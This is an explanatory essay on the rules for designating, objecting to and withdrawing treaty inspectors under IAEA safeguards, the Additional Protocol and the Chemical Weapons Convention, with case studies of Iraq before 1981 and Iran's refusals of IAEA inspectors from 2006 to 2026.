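# Designation, nationality balance and state rejection of treaty inspectors

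## How treaty inspectors are chosen and what a state may refuse

Treaty inspectors are people who enter a state to check that it is keeping an arms control or non-proliferation agreement. They measure nuclear material, take samples, check records and question staff, often at sites where the state would rather not have foreigners. The state wants some control over who comes because an inspector might be a spy or answer to a hostile government. Whoever runs the inspections worries that a state with something to hide, if allowed to choose its inspectors, would pick people unlikely to find it. The rules on choosing and refusing inspectors are a compromise between these concerns and differ from treaty to treaty.

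The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, under arrangements called safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force on 29 April 1997. The OPCW has 193 member states and about 500 staff, according to the United Nations Evaluation Group.

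### Where inspectors come from

In party-on-party inspection, treaty members send their own nationals to inspect one another. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. That arrangement lasted thirteen years. An institutional inspectorate consists of an international organisation's own employees, who work for no single state. The OPCW, which the Chemical Weapons Convention created, has about 100 of them. A treaty can also use inspectors from an existing body. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on the IAEA and requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency, as the IAEA (2022) explains in its safeguards glossary.

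Bilateral treaties nearly always use the other party's nationals as inspectors. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari reviewed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015. They found party-on-party inspectors in 95% of bilateral cases, and institutional inspectors in 47.4% of multilateral cases but only 4.9% of bilateral ones. These percentages are consistent with a count of mechanisms rather than treaties, since 18 of 38 and 3 of 61 would give the same shares. To explain the difference, they argue that two governments can manage mutual visits but hundreds of mutual inspections are very hard to coordinate, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

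The consequences of refusing inspectors also depend on who sends them. Under a treaty where the parties inspect each other, a government that turns away the other's inspectors can expect its own to be turned away in return. An international organisation cannot retaliate in this way, but it can propose someone else or complain to its member states.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues collected their figures with artificial intelligence in mind. They argue that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, with on-site inspections to back up continuous monitoring of computing. The inspectors would probably be specialists who could earn several times as much at AI companies, so each one would be hard to replace if a government refused them.

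### From recruitment to the site gate

The Director General of the IAEA appoints its inspectors, but the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, must also approve them. The IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961) records the Board's decision that the Director General must submit applications for professional inspection posts to it before making the appointments. A state that dislikes a candidate can speak against them at this stage only if it has a seat on the Board, and even then it is only one of 35 members. New inspectors also take a six-month introductory course with ten modules, which 11 of them completed in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

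A newly appointed IAEA inspector must be designated separately for each state where she will work. Designation is the formal step that makes a named person eligible to inspect in that state. The usual rules come from the comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which a state without nuclear weapons places all its nuclear material under IAEA verification. These agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online. The Director General sends the state the inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts her.

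An objection is an inspected state's refusal of a named inspector, and it is the first point at which the state can stop an inspector by itself. The state can object before designation or at any time after it. If it withdraws its acceptance of someone already designated, the result is de-designation. In either case, the IAEA must propose an alternative, and the state need not explain its refusal. Some treaties could in principle allow only a for-cause objection, which rests on grounds the treaty lists, such as a criminal conviction, but the model safeguards agreement has no such list.

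The state must grant a visa "as quickly as possible" to each designated inspector who needs one, but a government can still keep out an inspector it has accepted by delaying the application. Timing matters even when the state does not intend to obstruct. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) notes that if the agency had to request a visa before a visit, the request would reveal that the visit was coming. States are therefore supposed to issue visas in advance, valid for multiple entries over at least a year.

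The agency then assigns the inspector to a team for a particular inspection. Notice of a routine inspection must name the inspectors. It reaches the state at least 24 hours ahead for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week ahead in most other cases. Because the state may object at any time, the notice gives it a late chance to have the inspector removed from the team, and the model agreement's paragraphs on designation do not prevent this. The agency can avoid the problem for some routine inspections, which it may carry out without notice.

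Officials at the border or the site gate can still delay an inspector. The state may send escorts with the inspectors, provided the escorts do not delay them. The 1961 rules also let the state choose where inspectors enter the country and which routes they take.

Two later texts, the Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, close some of these gaps. The Additional Protocol is a supplementary agreement that widens the IAEA's access and simplifies designation. The Convention's rules for inspectors are in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

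| | Model comprehensive safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to answer a proposal | 30 days | Three months | 30 days after acknowledging the list of names |
| Effect of silence | No designation | Acceptance | Acceptance |
| Objection after designation | At any time | At any time | At any time, but effective only after 30 days |
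| Visa | As quickly as possible | Within a month of a request, valid for at least one year | Within 30 days of acknowledging the list, valid for at least two years |
| Body that hears about damaging refusals | Board of Governors | Board of Governors | Executive Council |

The rules differ most in how they treat a state that does not reply. Under the model agreement, the Director General may designate only people whom the state has accepted, so a government can block an inspector by not replying. Under tacit acceptance, a proposed inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects by a deadline. The IAEA prefers tacit acceptance because slow replies can disrupt its work just as refusals can, and many states use it. It is binding on states that have an Additional Protocol, as 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force did at the end of June 2025.

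The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about late objections. Once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, the state may not seek to remove anyone named on the team. It must let the team into the country immediately and, where necessary, help it reach the site within 12 hours of arrival. A state may reject inspectors before it is notified of an inspection, and here too it need not give a reason.

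### A person, a passport, a visa or a site

An objection to a named person is the narrowest kind of refusal. A state can also refuse a whole nationality, and the United States does so by statute. *22 USC 8162*, reproduced by OpenJurist, bars an inspector, whatever her record, from entering the United States to inspect under the Additional Protocol if she is a national of a country that the Secretary of State lists as a supporter of international terrorism. A state with no such law could get the same result by objecting to each national in turn, since it does not have to give reasons.

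Withholding a visa has the same practical effect as objecting to an inspector. The agreement gives a state the right to object, but a state that accepts an inspector and then refuses her a visa is breaking an obligation. It may still prefer to withhold the visa, because the inspector remains on the list of designated people, and the clauses that send repeated refusals to the Board or the Executive Council apply to refusals to accept inspectors, not to visas.

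Refusing access to a site is different from rejecting an inspector or a nationality, but the cases are easy to confuse because each keeps an inspector out. After the attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025, for example, Iran went on admitting inspectors to unaffected facilities but kept them out of the ones that had been hit. By March, the IAEA (2026) had gone more than eight months without access to the country's declared stocks of enriched uranium. The agency had stopped all its field verification in Iran in February, as the IAEA (2026) told its Board in June. Sending different inspectors would not have opened the damaged sites. A reasonable test is whether the state would have admitted a different inspector, in which case it was objecting to the individual or their nationality.

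### The argument over a right of refusal

The case for letting states refuse individual inspectors begins with the authority they give up over those they admit. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the personal inviolability of diplomats. The host cannot arrest them or search their papers, and they may send coded messages to headquarters. Because the host cannot punish an inspector's misconduct, it has good reason to want a say in who is sent. Diplomatic immunity is balanced in the same way, since a host country may expel any diplomat without explaining why.

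A state may also want to refuse an inspector because of what she could learn. According to IAEA guidance, misuse of the information states provide could threaten their national security or the competitiveness of their nuclear industry. The agency must keep this information confidential, but an inspector will still remember the processes she has watched, and the host cannot know whom she will work for next. Because of this danger, US law requires government personnel to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times during Additional Protocol inspections, and requires the President to conduct counterintelligence assessments. A government that had to admit anyone the organisation chose might also stay out of the treaty, and then nobody would inspect it. If the organisation can send an equally good colleague instead, the right of refusal seems a small concession to keep such governments in.

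A state can also use the same right to exclude the inspectors most likely to catch it breaking the treaty. The proposal lists each inspector's qualifications, and the government knows from earlier inspections who asks difficult questions. In 2010 Yukiya Amano, then Director General of the IAEA, complained to the Board that Iran had objected to two inspectors who had recently worked there. He said that Iran's repeated objections to people with experience of its nuclear fuel cycle hampered inspection, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints new head of inspections*. In 2023 Iran barred around a third of the experienced inspectors, according to Iran International.

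Replacements for rejected inspectors may be hard to find. In 2022 the IAEA had some 870 safeguards staff from nearly 100 countries, but only about 275 were inspectors, and few of those can have known any one country's plants well. A newcomer can finish the introductory course in six months, but getting to know a particular enrichment hall takes years of visits. An inspector may also hesitate to ask an awkward question if she knows it could end her designation. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, quotes the designation clause under the heading "Inspectors are approved by the inspected". Because the state gives no reason for a rejection, outsiders cannot easily tell a real security concern from an attempt to hide something.

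Neither organisation has to accept unlimited refusals. The IAEA's Director General can refer a state to the Board if its repeated refusals would impede inspections. The OPCW's Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council, a body of member states. Every state must also accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them. These checks probably work better against a government that refuses many inspectors than against one that refuses a few carefully chosen ones.

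Much of the disagreement is about how replaceable an inspector is. If the job is to count sealed containers against a list, a colleague can do it equally well, and a refusal causes the inspectorate little more than some paperwork. Refusal matters more when the inspection depends on someone who remembers the site well enough to notice a pipe that was not there three years ago.

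## Designation and objection under IAEA safeguards agreements

In October 1956, 81 countries approved the IAEA's founding document, the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Article XII.A.6 requires the agency to consult the inspected state before designating an inspector but leaves the decision to the agency. A veto for states came later, first in guidance for negotiators and then in the model safeguards agreement.

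### From consultation to consent

The Statute's safeguards were fairly modest. Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that they were chiefly for individual nuclear plants or supplies of fuel. A country that asked for help with a reactor would also receive inspectors. The Statute forbids agency staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency and forbids governments to try to influence them, so in principle an inspector's nationality should not matter.

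The IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960) records two proposals to the Board of Governors about where inspectors should come from. One would have allowed only regular agency officials to serve. The other would have let the inspected country, and any country that had supplied the nuclear material or equipment, ask for an inspector of its own choosing to join the team. A team at an imported reactor might then have included one inspector from the buyer and one from the seller. The Board postponed the decision for a year and then chose agency officials.

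The 1960 paper also contains the rule on refusals, which the IAEA reissued in 1961 with the same wording. The rule's 30-day deadline for a reply, duty to propose someone else after an objection and referral to the Board all later went into the model agreement. The rule also required the Director General to hold any further consultations the state wanted about a candidate. These provisions bound a state only if its own agreement with the agency included them.

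The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to inspection. Soon afterward, governments negotiated a model agreement for this purpose, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 9 of the model, which FAS reproduces, requires the agency to "secure the consent of the State" to each inspector's designation. This gave the state the final decision, which the Statute had left to the agency. Governments probably wanted more control over inspectors because they were accepting many more inspections.

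### A refusal, step by step

If the IAEA proposes a new inspector for an enrichment plant on 1 March, the state has until 31 March to reply. If the state refuses her on the last day and the agency proposes someone else on 7 April, the new deadline is 7 May. The state can refuse that inspector too, and the model agreement does not limit the number of refusals.

If the state accepts the second candidate, the Director General may designate him and must then tell the state. The state can still object when a notice of inspection names him, or a year later. When the state asks for a designation to end, the Director General must immediately inform it of the withdrawal, so the inspector cannot finish the work he has started. The Director General can also withdraw an inspector on his own initiative.

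One exception applies to a state whose agreement has just come into force. The agency then needs inspectors quickly to check the design of the plants and verify the state's first declaration of its nuclear material. The two sides should complete designations for this work within 30 days if they can. If they cannot, the agency designates inspectors temporarily, so that delays in designation need not hold up the first inspections. No similar provision covers a later shortage of accepted inspectors.

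### When refusals reach the Board

Paragraph 9 has a single remedy for abuse of the veto. If a state's "repeated refusal" to accept inspectors would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". The drafters did not define any of these terms, so a state that rejects five people in one letter has arguably refused once or five times. The 1961 guidance allowed a referral when, in the Director General's opinion, refusals would impede inspections. The model agreement omits the reference to his opinion, which gives a state more room to argue that the test is objective and has not been met.

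The easiest way to judge whether refusals impede inspections is to check whether enough inspectors remain to do the work. The model agreement limits routine inspection in person-days. A person-day is up to eight hours of access to a plant by one inspector. A reactor can receive at most 50 a year. For a larger plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the limit is 30 × √E person-days a year, but it cannot be set below 450. E is the greater of the plant's stock and yearly throughput, measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium has an E of 400 and a limit of 600 person-days. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year there, six are enough, and a government could reject dozens of people and still leave the agency with that many.

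But the six remaining inspectors might know little about plutonium. On a broader reading, a state impedes inspections by removing the most skilled inspectors, even if every visit goes ahead. The wording allows this reading, and because it refers to refusals that "would" impede inspections, the Director General need not wait for an inspection to fail. This kind of obstruction is much harder to prove, though, because the agency would have to show what a missing expert would have noticed. Nuclear Engineering International reported that when Iran withdrew the designations of several enrichment specialists in 2023, Director General Rafael Grossi condemned the decision but called it "formally permitted" by the safeguards agreement.

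The Board seems never to have published a decision that a state breached this clause. In 2010 Yukiya Amano complained to the Board about Iran's objections, and in June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse its withdrawals but imposed no penalty.

The Board also has broader powers it could use against a state that rejected nearly every proposed inspector. Under paragraph 18, it can call on a state to take any step that is essential and urgent for verification, even while a dispute about the agreement is pending. Under paragraph 19, if it finds that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. Either side can also take most disputes to a three-member arbitral tribunal, whose decisions are binding. The agency would probably struggle to win a case over a single rejected inspector, because the state needs no grounds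 for its objection.

### Iraq before 1981

Iraq's choice of inspectors became a public issue after 7 June 1981, when Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that the IAEA had been inspecting. Twelve days later Roger Richter, who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, testified before American senators. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981) records his statement that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected sites in Iraq since 1976. Iraq had recently approved a French inspector, but he had not yet visited. Richter attributed the reliance on Soviet and Hungarian inspectors to states' right to veto inspectors from any country they chose, a right he said they regularly used.

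Richter had not seen these inspections. He was the only American in the IAEA section that covered Iraq, and he had inspected reactors in Israel, India and Turkey. But Gruemm, the agency's head of safeguards, pointed out in *Safeguards and Tamuz* that Richter had never been to Iraq. Richter had been in the section for only about two years, so he must have learned about the late 1970s from files or colleagues. Still, an inspector would normally know which of his colleagues went to Baghdad.

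None of those who replied to Richter disputed his account of the inspectors' nationalities. Gruemm defended the inspections in detail without mentioning nationality. The two inspectors he named from a visit in November 1981 were French and Soviet, which fits Richter's account. A State Department spokesman told reporters to put the question to the IAEA in Vienna, according to JTA's *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms*. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* similarly reported that Iraq had usually refused visas to inspectors without a Soviet or East European passport. "Usually" is weaker than Richter's "all", and the newspaper may have been relying on him. Iraq very probably restricted the inspectors it accepted to a few nationalities, though there may have been exceptions.

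It is less clear how Iraq restricted the inspectors' nationalities. Richter described a veto, which the safeguards agreement allowed. The newspaper described visa refusals, which would have broken the agreement if Iraq had already accepted the inspectors concerned. The IAEA may also have learned which nationalities Iraq would accept and stopped proposing others. In that case Iraq would have refused few inspectors, and the Director General would have had nothing to refer to the Board.

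Iraq's restrictions would hardly have met the test for a referral, because the agency needed few inspectors there. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly half of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Gruemm wrote that the agency had therefore decided on two or three inspections a year. A couple of Soviet and Hungarian inspectors could carry those out. The agency planned to inspect every two weeks once Iraq had enough fresh fuel for a weapon, and a short list of acceptable inspectors would then have constrained it.

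Richter told the senators that an inspector who reached an adverse conclusion would have to consider how it might affect his own country's relations with Iraq. The hearing's appendix contains a reply under the IAEA's name, although American officials seem to have written it and shown it to the agency. The reply acknowledges that states approve inspectors individually, and adds that this right had been important in getting states to accept safeguards at all. It also calls collusion with an inspected state "extremely unlikely", because inspectors were motivated and came from a mix of countries. That may have been a fair description of the inspectorate in general, but it does not answer Richter's point about Iraq, where the inspectors seem to have had only two nationalities among them.

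How much this mattered depends on the inspectors' task. In November 1981 they counted 39 fuel assemblies and found that the total matched earlier inspections. That count should be the same whether a Hungarian or an American makes it. Richter was more concerned that Iraq might secretly make plutonium by putting natural uranium into the reactor. Gruemm replied that the most effective method would need 15 to 20 extra elements among the fuel and more uranium around the core, and that inspectors would easily see the change. His argument relies on inspectors looking carefully and being willing to report what they see, so the choice of inspector matters more for detecting such a change than for counting fuel.

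Even an impartial inspector could not have gone wherever he liked in Iraq. Richter complained that inspectors had no right to enter laboratories next to the reactor unless Iraq declared nuclear material in them. After the Gulf War it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings adjacent to those the IAEA was inspecting. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) attributes the failure to detect it mainly to the safeguards system, which confined inspectors to particular points in declared facilities. Iraq's choice of nationalities may have made inspections less thorough, but a wider range of nationalities would not have given inspectors access to the adjacent buildings.

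### What the Additional Protocol changed

The discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. It was mainly a response to the access problem, but Article 11 also introduced tacit acceptance. The Director General notifies the state when the Board approves someone as a safeguards inspector, and the state is taken to have accepted that person unless it rejects them within three months of receiving the notice. The notice counts as received seven days after the agency sends it by registered mail, so a government cannot delay the deadline by claiming that the letter never came. Article 12 replaced "as quickly as possible" with a one-month deadline for visas.

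The Protocol gives a state three months to respond instead of 30 days, but the inspector now becomes eligible if the state misses the deadline, which previously had no consequence. The agency can also send the same notice of the Board's approval to every state with a Protocol and no longer needs to seek an answer from each one.

The negotiators do not seem to have argued much about designation. The IAEA's staff supplied a draft in May 1996, and a committee of member states worked on it from July 1996 to April 1997. The second volume of the history by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) does not include designation among the major issues before the committee, which included environmental sampling, advance notice of visits and the protection of confidential information. The IAEA's summary of what the Board thought would help to detect undeclared activities also omits designation. It lists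 more information, environmental sampling and greater physical access.

Any account of the reasons for the change is therefore partly guesswork. Some governments in the talks wanted a stronger agency, while others cared more about reducing the cost and burden of safeguards on industry. Automatic designation would have suited both, since it reduced paperwork and placed no new demands on plant operators. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, already had a similar rule, and Rosenthal and colleagues list the Convention among the influences on the early work to strengthen safeguards.

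States can still veto inspectors both before and after designation, and the "repeated refusal" clause is unchanged. The Protocol also does not stop a state from refusing every inspector of a given nationality, as the United States does by law for some countries. Under these rules, Iraq could have continued to accept only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors, as long as it rejected the others on time.

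States also had to agree to the new procedure, and some of those with the most to inspect were reluctant to do so. In March 2009, six non-nuclear-weapon members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico) had more than one nuclear facility but no Additional Protocol in place.

### How common are refusals by nationality?

No published figures seem to show how many states refuse inspectors because of their nationality or language, or how much these refusals hinder the IAEA's planning. Richter's remark that states regularly used their veto is evidence that the practice was familiar in 1981, but he gave no numbers. Even the agency may often have to guess whether a state objected to an inspector's nationality, to their language or to them personally.

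Suppose the IAEA wants to send one of its roughly 275 inspectors on a trip through three countries, each of which refuses a fifth of the inspectorate. If the refusals are unrelated, only about 141 inspectors can make the whole trip. If all three countries object to the same nationalities, 220 can make it, which makes scheduling much easier, but the other 55 cannot work in any of the three.

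## Iran's refusals of IAEA inspectors, 2006 to 2026

Iran has repeatedly refused IAEA inspectors since 2006. The agency reported most of these refusals to its Board, so they are probably better documented than any other state's. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, does not oblige it to explain a refusal, but Iranian officials have usually done so.

| Date | Inspectors refused | Reason Iranian officials gave |
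| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2006 | 4 already designated | Leaking information, in the case of a Belgian who was probably one of the four |
| January 2007 | 38 already designated and 10 newly proposed | Unprofessional conduct, and their governments' part in a UN resolution against Iran |
| June 2010 | 2 already designated | False reports and leaks |
| Autumn 2019 | 1 already designated | An explosives alarm at the Natanz enrichment plant |
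| 2023, before 16 September | 1 already designated | None made public |
| 16 September 2023 | "Several" already designated, or eight according to a diplomat | "Political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain |

If the diplomat was right, Iran has refused a little over 60 people, 48 of them in a single letter.

### The letter of January 2007

On 23 December 2006 the UN Security Council told Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. In a letter the IAEA received on 17 January 2007, Iran declined to approve ten people the agency had proposed as replacements for inspectors who had left its staff, and objected to 38 inspectors it had previously accepted. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), an IAEA report to the Board, gives both figures. Press coverage concentrated on the 38 inspectors.

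Iranian officials gave several reasons for the decision. A senior member of parliament called it the first step under a new law that required the government to revise its cooperation with the agency, as McDonough reported in *Iran Bars 38 IAEA Inspectors* (2007). Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors* (2007) reports other reasons, which an unnamed diplomat gave to Iran's state news agency. He accused inspectors of unprofessional conduct and said that Iran would ban inspectors whose countries were behind measures such as the December resolution until those countries changed their policy. Inspectors could not resolve this second objection themselves, because it concerned their governments' actions.

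The same diplomat said Iran had earlier asked the agency to remove a Belgian inspector, whom he accused of passing confidential information to other countries and the media. The Belgian was probably one of four experienced inspectors whose removal Iran had been requesting since 2006.

IAEA spokeswoman Fleming (2007) said in *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* that enough inspectors remained designated for the agency to do its work. She gave no number because the agency treats the details of designation as confidential. OpEdNews (2007) repeated a German Press Agency report, based on sources inside the IAEA, that about 150 were left. The Iranian diplomat said the agency had proposed more than 200 people. Subtracting 48 from 200 leaves 152, so the two figures are consistent, although neither is official.

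The IAEA's complaints to Iran were about scheduling. It said the decision would reduce its operational flexibility and make its use of resources less efficient. In the same report, the IAEA said it could still verify that Iran had not diverted any declared nuclear material. It could not rule out undeclared activities, but it blamed this on Iran's failure to apply the Additional Protocol and answer old questions, and did not mention the missing inspectors.

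The refusal reduced the number of available inspectors just as the agency took on more visits. Iran was about to start up a large enrichment plant at Natanz, and the agency wanted equipment there that would send it data remotely. On 23 January Iran declined for the time being, and the agency agreed to rely on frequent visits by inspectors until the plant had 500 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. About 150 inspectors were still eligible, so the agency could probably cover the visits.

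### Two inspectors and a disputed paragraph

On 3 June 2010 Iran warned the IAEA that if confidential information leaked, its "first reaction" would be to withdraw the designation of the inspector concerned. A week later it objected to two inspectors who had recently worked in Iran, citing "false and wrong statements" in paragraph 28 of the Director General's May report. That paragraph covered electrochemical experiments with uranium at a laboratory in Tehran, judging from the references in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010). Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the two had leaked information before its official release and filed false reports, according to Agence France-Presse's *Two UN inspectors prevented from entering Iran* (2010).

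The IAEA rejected the accusation. Its press statement, *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), called the May report "fully accurate" and expressed full confidence in both inspectors. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano (Excerpts)* (2010), Amano told the Board that both knew the nuclear fuel cycle well and had long experience in Iran.

Iran's objection punished two inspectors for a report that the Director General had issued and continued to defend. It also showed later inspectors that Iran might remove them if it disliked a report based on their work. It is impossible to tell from published reports whether any inspector held back as a result, because one who softened a finding would be unlikely to say so.

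The Associated Press (2010) reported that by September Iran had banned more than 40 inspectors in four years, and that some Western governments on the Board thought this might breach the safeguards agreement. The number matches the IAEA's figures, which give 44 without the ten newcomers of 2007. But Iran had also accepted five new inspectors in letters of April and August 2010, the August letter coming two months after it objected to the pair. A government that approves newcomers can argue that it is not obstructing inspections.

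The IAEA acknowledged the five acceptances but complained about the loss of experience. In July it asked Iran to take back the 38 inspectors it had refused in 2007 and the four others, and in September Amano repeated the request for the 38.

### The alarm at Natanz

On 28 October 2019, an inspector set off an alarm at the entrance to the Natanz enrichment plant. According to Bloomberg's *Iran Nuclear Crisis Escalates With New Inspections Report*, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the detectors had picked up traces of explosives, and Iranian authorities questioned the inspector about traces in her handbag. Iran then cancelled her designation, which press reports often call accreditation.

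The two sides disagreed about what happened next. Cornel Feruta, the IAEA's acting head, told the Board that Iran had temporarily prevented her from leaving the country, which he called "not acceptable". Free Malaysia Today's *IAEA slams Iran for preventing inspector from leaving* (2019) reports that the ambassador denied anyone had detained her and said Iran had let her go while it was still investigating. In a milder account, quoted in *Iran will not allow security of nuclear facilities to be compromised*, Iran's atomic energy organisation said that security staff would not let her into the plant and that she decided to abandon her mission and fly home to Vienna.

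The IAEA disputed Iran's description of the incident but gave no details. Its public statement dealt with her treatment, so the cancellation is known mainly from Iran's announcement. Outsiders don't have enough information to tell whether the alarm was genuine. If it was false or staged, it gave Iran a pretext for excluding her. If it was genuine, Iran had a serious reason, and even a treaty that allowed objections only for cause would probably have let it exclude her.

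Iran was provisionally applying the Additional Protocol at the time, as it did from January 2016 to February 2021, but this did not protect the inspector.

### September 2023

In March 2023 Iran and the IAEA promised "a spirit of collaboration" in a joint statement. The statement covered more monitoring and Iran's answers to questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites. Progress stopped after a few months. Sometime before mid-September, Iran withdrew the designation of one experienced inspector. The agency has not published the date or a reason.

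Iran took the larger step on 16 September, when it informed the agency that it was withdrawing the designations of several inspectors. At a Board meeting earlier that week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany had led a call for Iran to cooperate immediately and had threatened to seek a resolution against it. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said on 16 September that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He said these inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants.

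Grossi did not say how many inspectors had lost their designations or where they came from. A diplomatic source put the number at eight, according to Voice of America's *Iran's Exclusion of Inspectors 'Extreme, Unjustified,' UN Watchdog Says*. Another diplomat in Vienna said that Iran had removed all the French and German members of the inspection team, and that the team already had no Americans or Britons, according to Dawn (2023). The Iranian news agency Tasnim also identified the inspectors as French and German in *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*.

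Iran's foreign ministry called the step a response to "political abuses" by the four Western governments. Its spokesman, Nasser Kanani, accused them of using the Board for their own purposes, according to Agence France-Presse's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Iran could retaliate against the nationals of only two of the four countries, because it no longer accepted inspectors from the others.

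Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor as head of the atomic energy organisation, was more explicit on 4 October. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) quotes a press report of his remark that the dismissed inspectors came from "three European countries" whose political behaviour had been harsh. The third country was presumably Britain. His remark does not quite fit the Vienna diplomat's account, unless the inspector Iran had removed earlier in the year was British or Eslami was grouping the three governments together. *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023) reports that Eslami also said the inspectors themselves had "politically oriented agendas". Published reports do not describe anything the inspectors did to justify that accusation.

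Grossi condemned the "formally permitted" withdrawals as "disproportionate and unprecedented". Iran had removed 38 inspectors at once in 2007, so the number was not unprecedented. In November Grossi explained that he meant the link between a government's statements and the removal of inspectors who held its passport. The Iranian diplomat had anonymously threatened exactly this kind of removal in 2007, and by 2023 the head of Iran's nuclear programme was making the link publicly.

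A rule based on nationality may explain the loss of expertise even if Iran had no plan to target experts. France and Germany are among the few countries with commercial enrichment plants, so their nationals are more likely than most to join the IAEA with a background in enrichment. About two-thirds of the core group also kept their designations, which would be odd if Iran's main aim had been to remove centrifuge experts. Iran may still have been pleased with the result. It knew which inspectors visited its enrichment plants, and it did not restore the withdrawn designations when Grossi told it what the loss would mean.

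### How much the inspections suffered

Eslami defended the decision in December 2023 by saying that Iran still accepted 120 inspectors and that they were visiting its sites, according to Iran International's *Iran Calls For Sanctions Relief To Fulfill Nuclear Commitments* (2023). If this figure and the diplomat's count of eight removals are both right, Iran had removed about 6% of the inspectors it accepted. Eight people would also be a third of the core group if that group had about 24 members. Most of the 120 probably could go to Iran but rarely did, since 120 is more than two-fifths of the agency's whole inspectorate.

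The IAEA seems never to have published a count of inspections that it cancelled or cut short because of the refusals. Its reports suggest that routine measurement continued. In November 2023 it still reported that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had grown by nearly seven kilograms to 128 kilograms, and that Iran had installed one more group of centrifuges at Natanz. Just before the attacks of June 2025, nearly two years after the core group lost a third of its members, the agency estimated the same stock at 440.9 kilograms. It had verified 432.9 kilograms (98%) of this itself, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

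The loss of quality is harder to measure. The IAEA reported that the withdrawals "directly and seriously" affected its work, especially at the enrichment plants, but gave no example of anything inspectors had missed. The New Arab's *IAEA slams Iran's inspector exclusion as 'unjustified'* quotes a second diplomat as saying that the excluded inspectors had "rare expertise and knowledge of the locations".

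Two earlier cases show where such expertise matters. In 2010, samples from Natanz contained particles of uranium enriched to between 5% and 7.1%, although Iran had declared that the plant stayed below 5%. Iran attributed them to a known effect of starting up a cascade, a set of connected centrifuges, and the agency found that its evidence did not contradict this. In early 2023, the agency was asking about particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, not far below the 90% typically used in weapons. It again concluded that Iran's explanation was "not inconsistent" with what it knew. Any trained inspector can wipe a surface for a sample, but judging whether a brief rise in enrichment is an accident requires someone who knows how cascades behave and, ideally, remembers how this one looked on the last visit.

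The excluded inspectors could presumably still examine samples and reports in Vienna, so the agency kept some of the benefit of their knowledge. But they could no longer visit the plants, and anything their colleagues overlooked there would not appear in the agency's reports. The published evidence therefore does not prove Grossi's claim of serious damage, though the claim may well be correct. The figures for the enriched uranium stock show that the damage had limits.

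The agency complained much more strongly about eight inspectors in 2023 than about 48 in 2007, probably in part because Iran's programme had become more dangerous. In early 2007 Iran was enriching small amounts of uranium to below 5% at a pilot plant, and by 2023 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Inspectors' experience with enrichment mattered more by then, and the agency had less time to correct a mistake.

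### The response in Vienna

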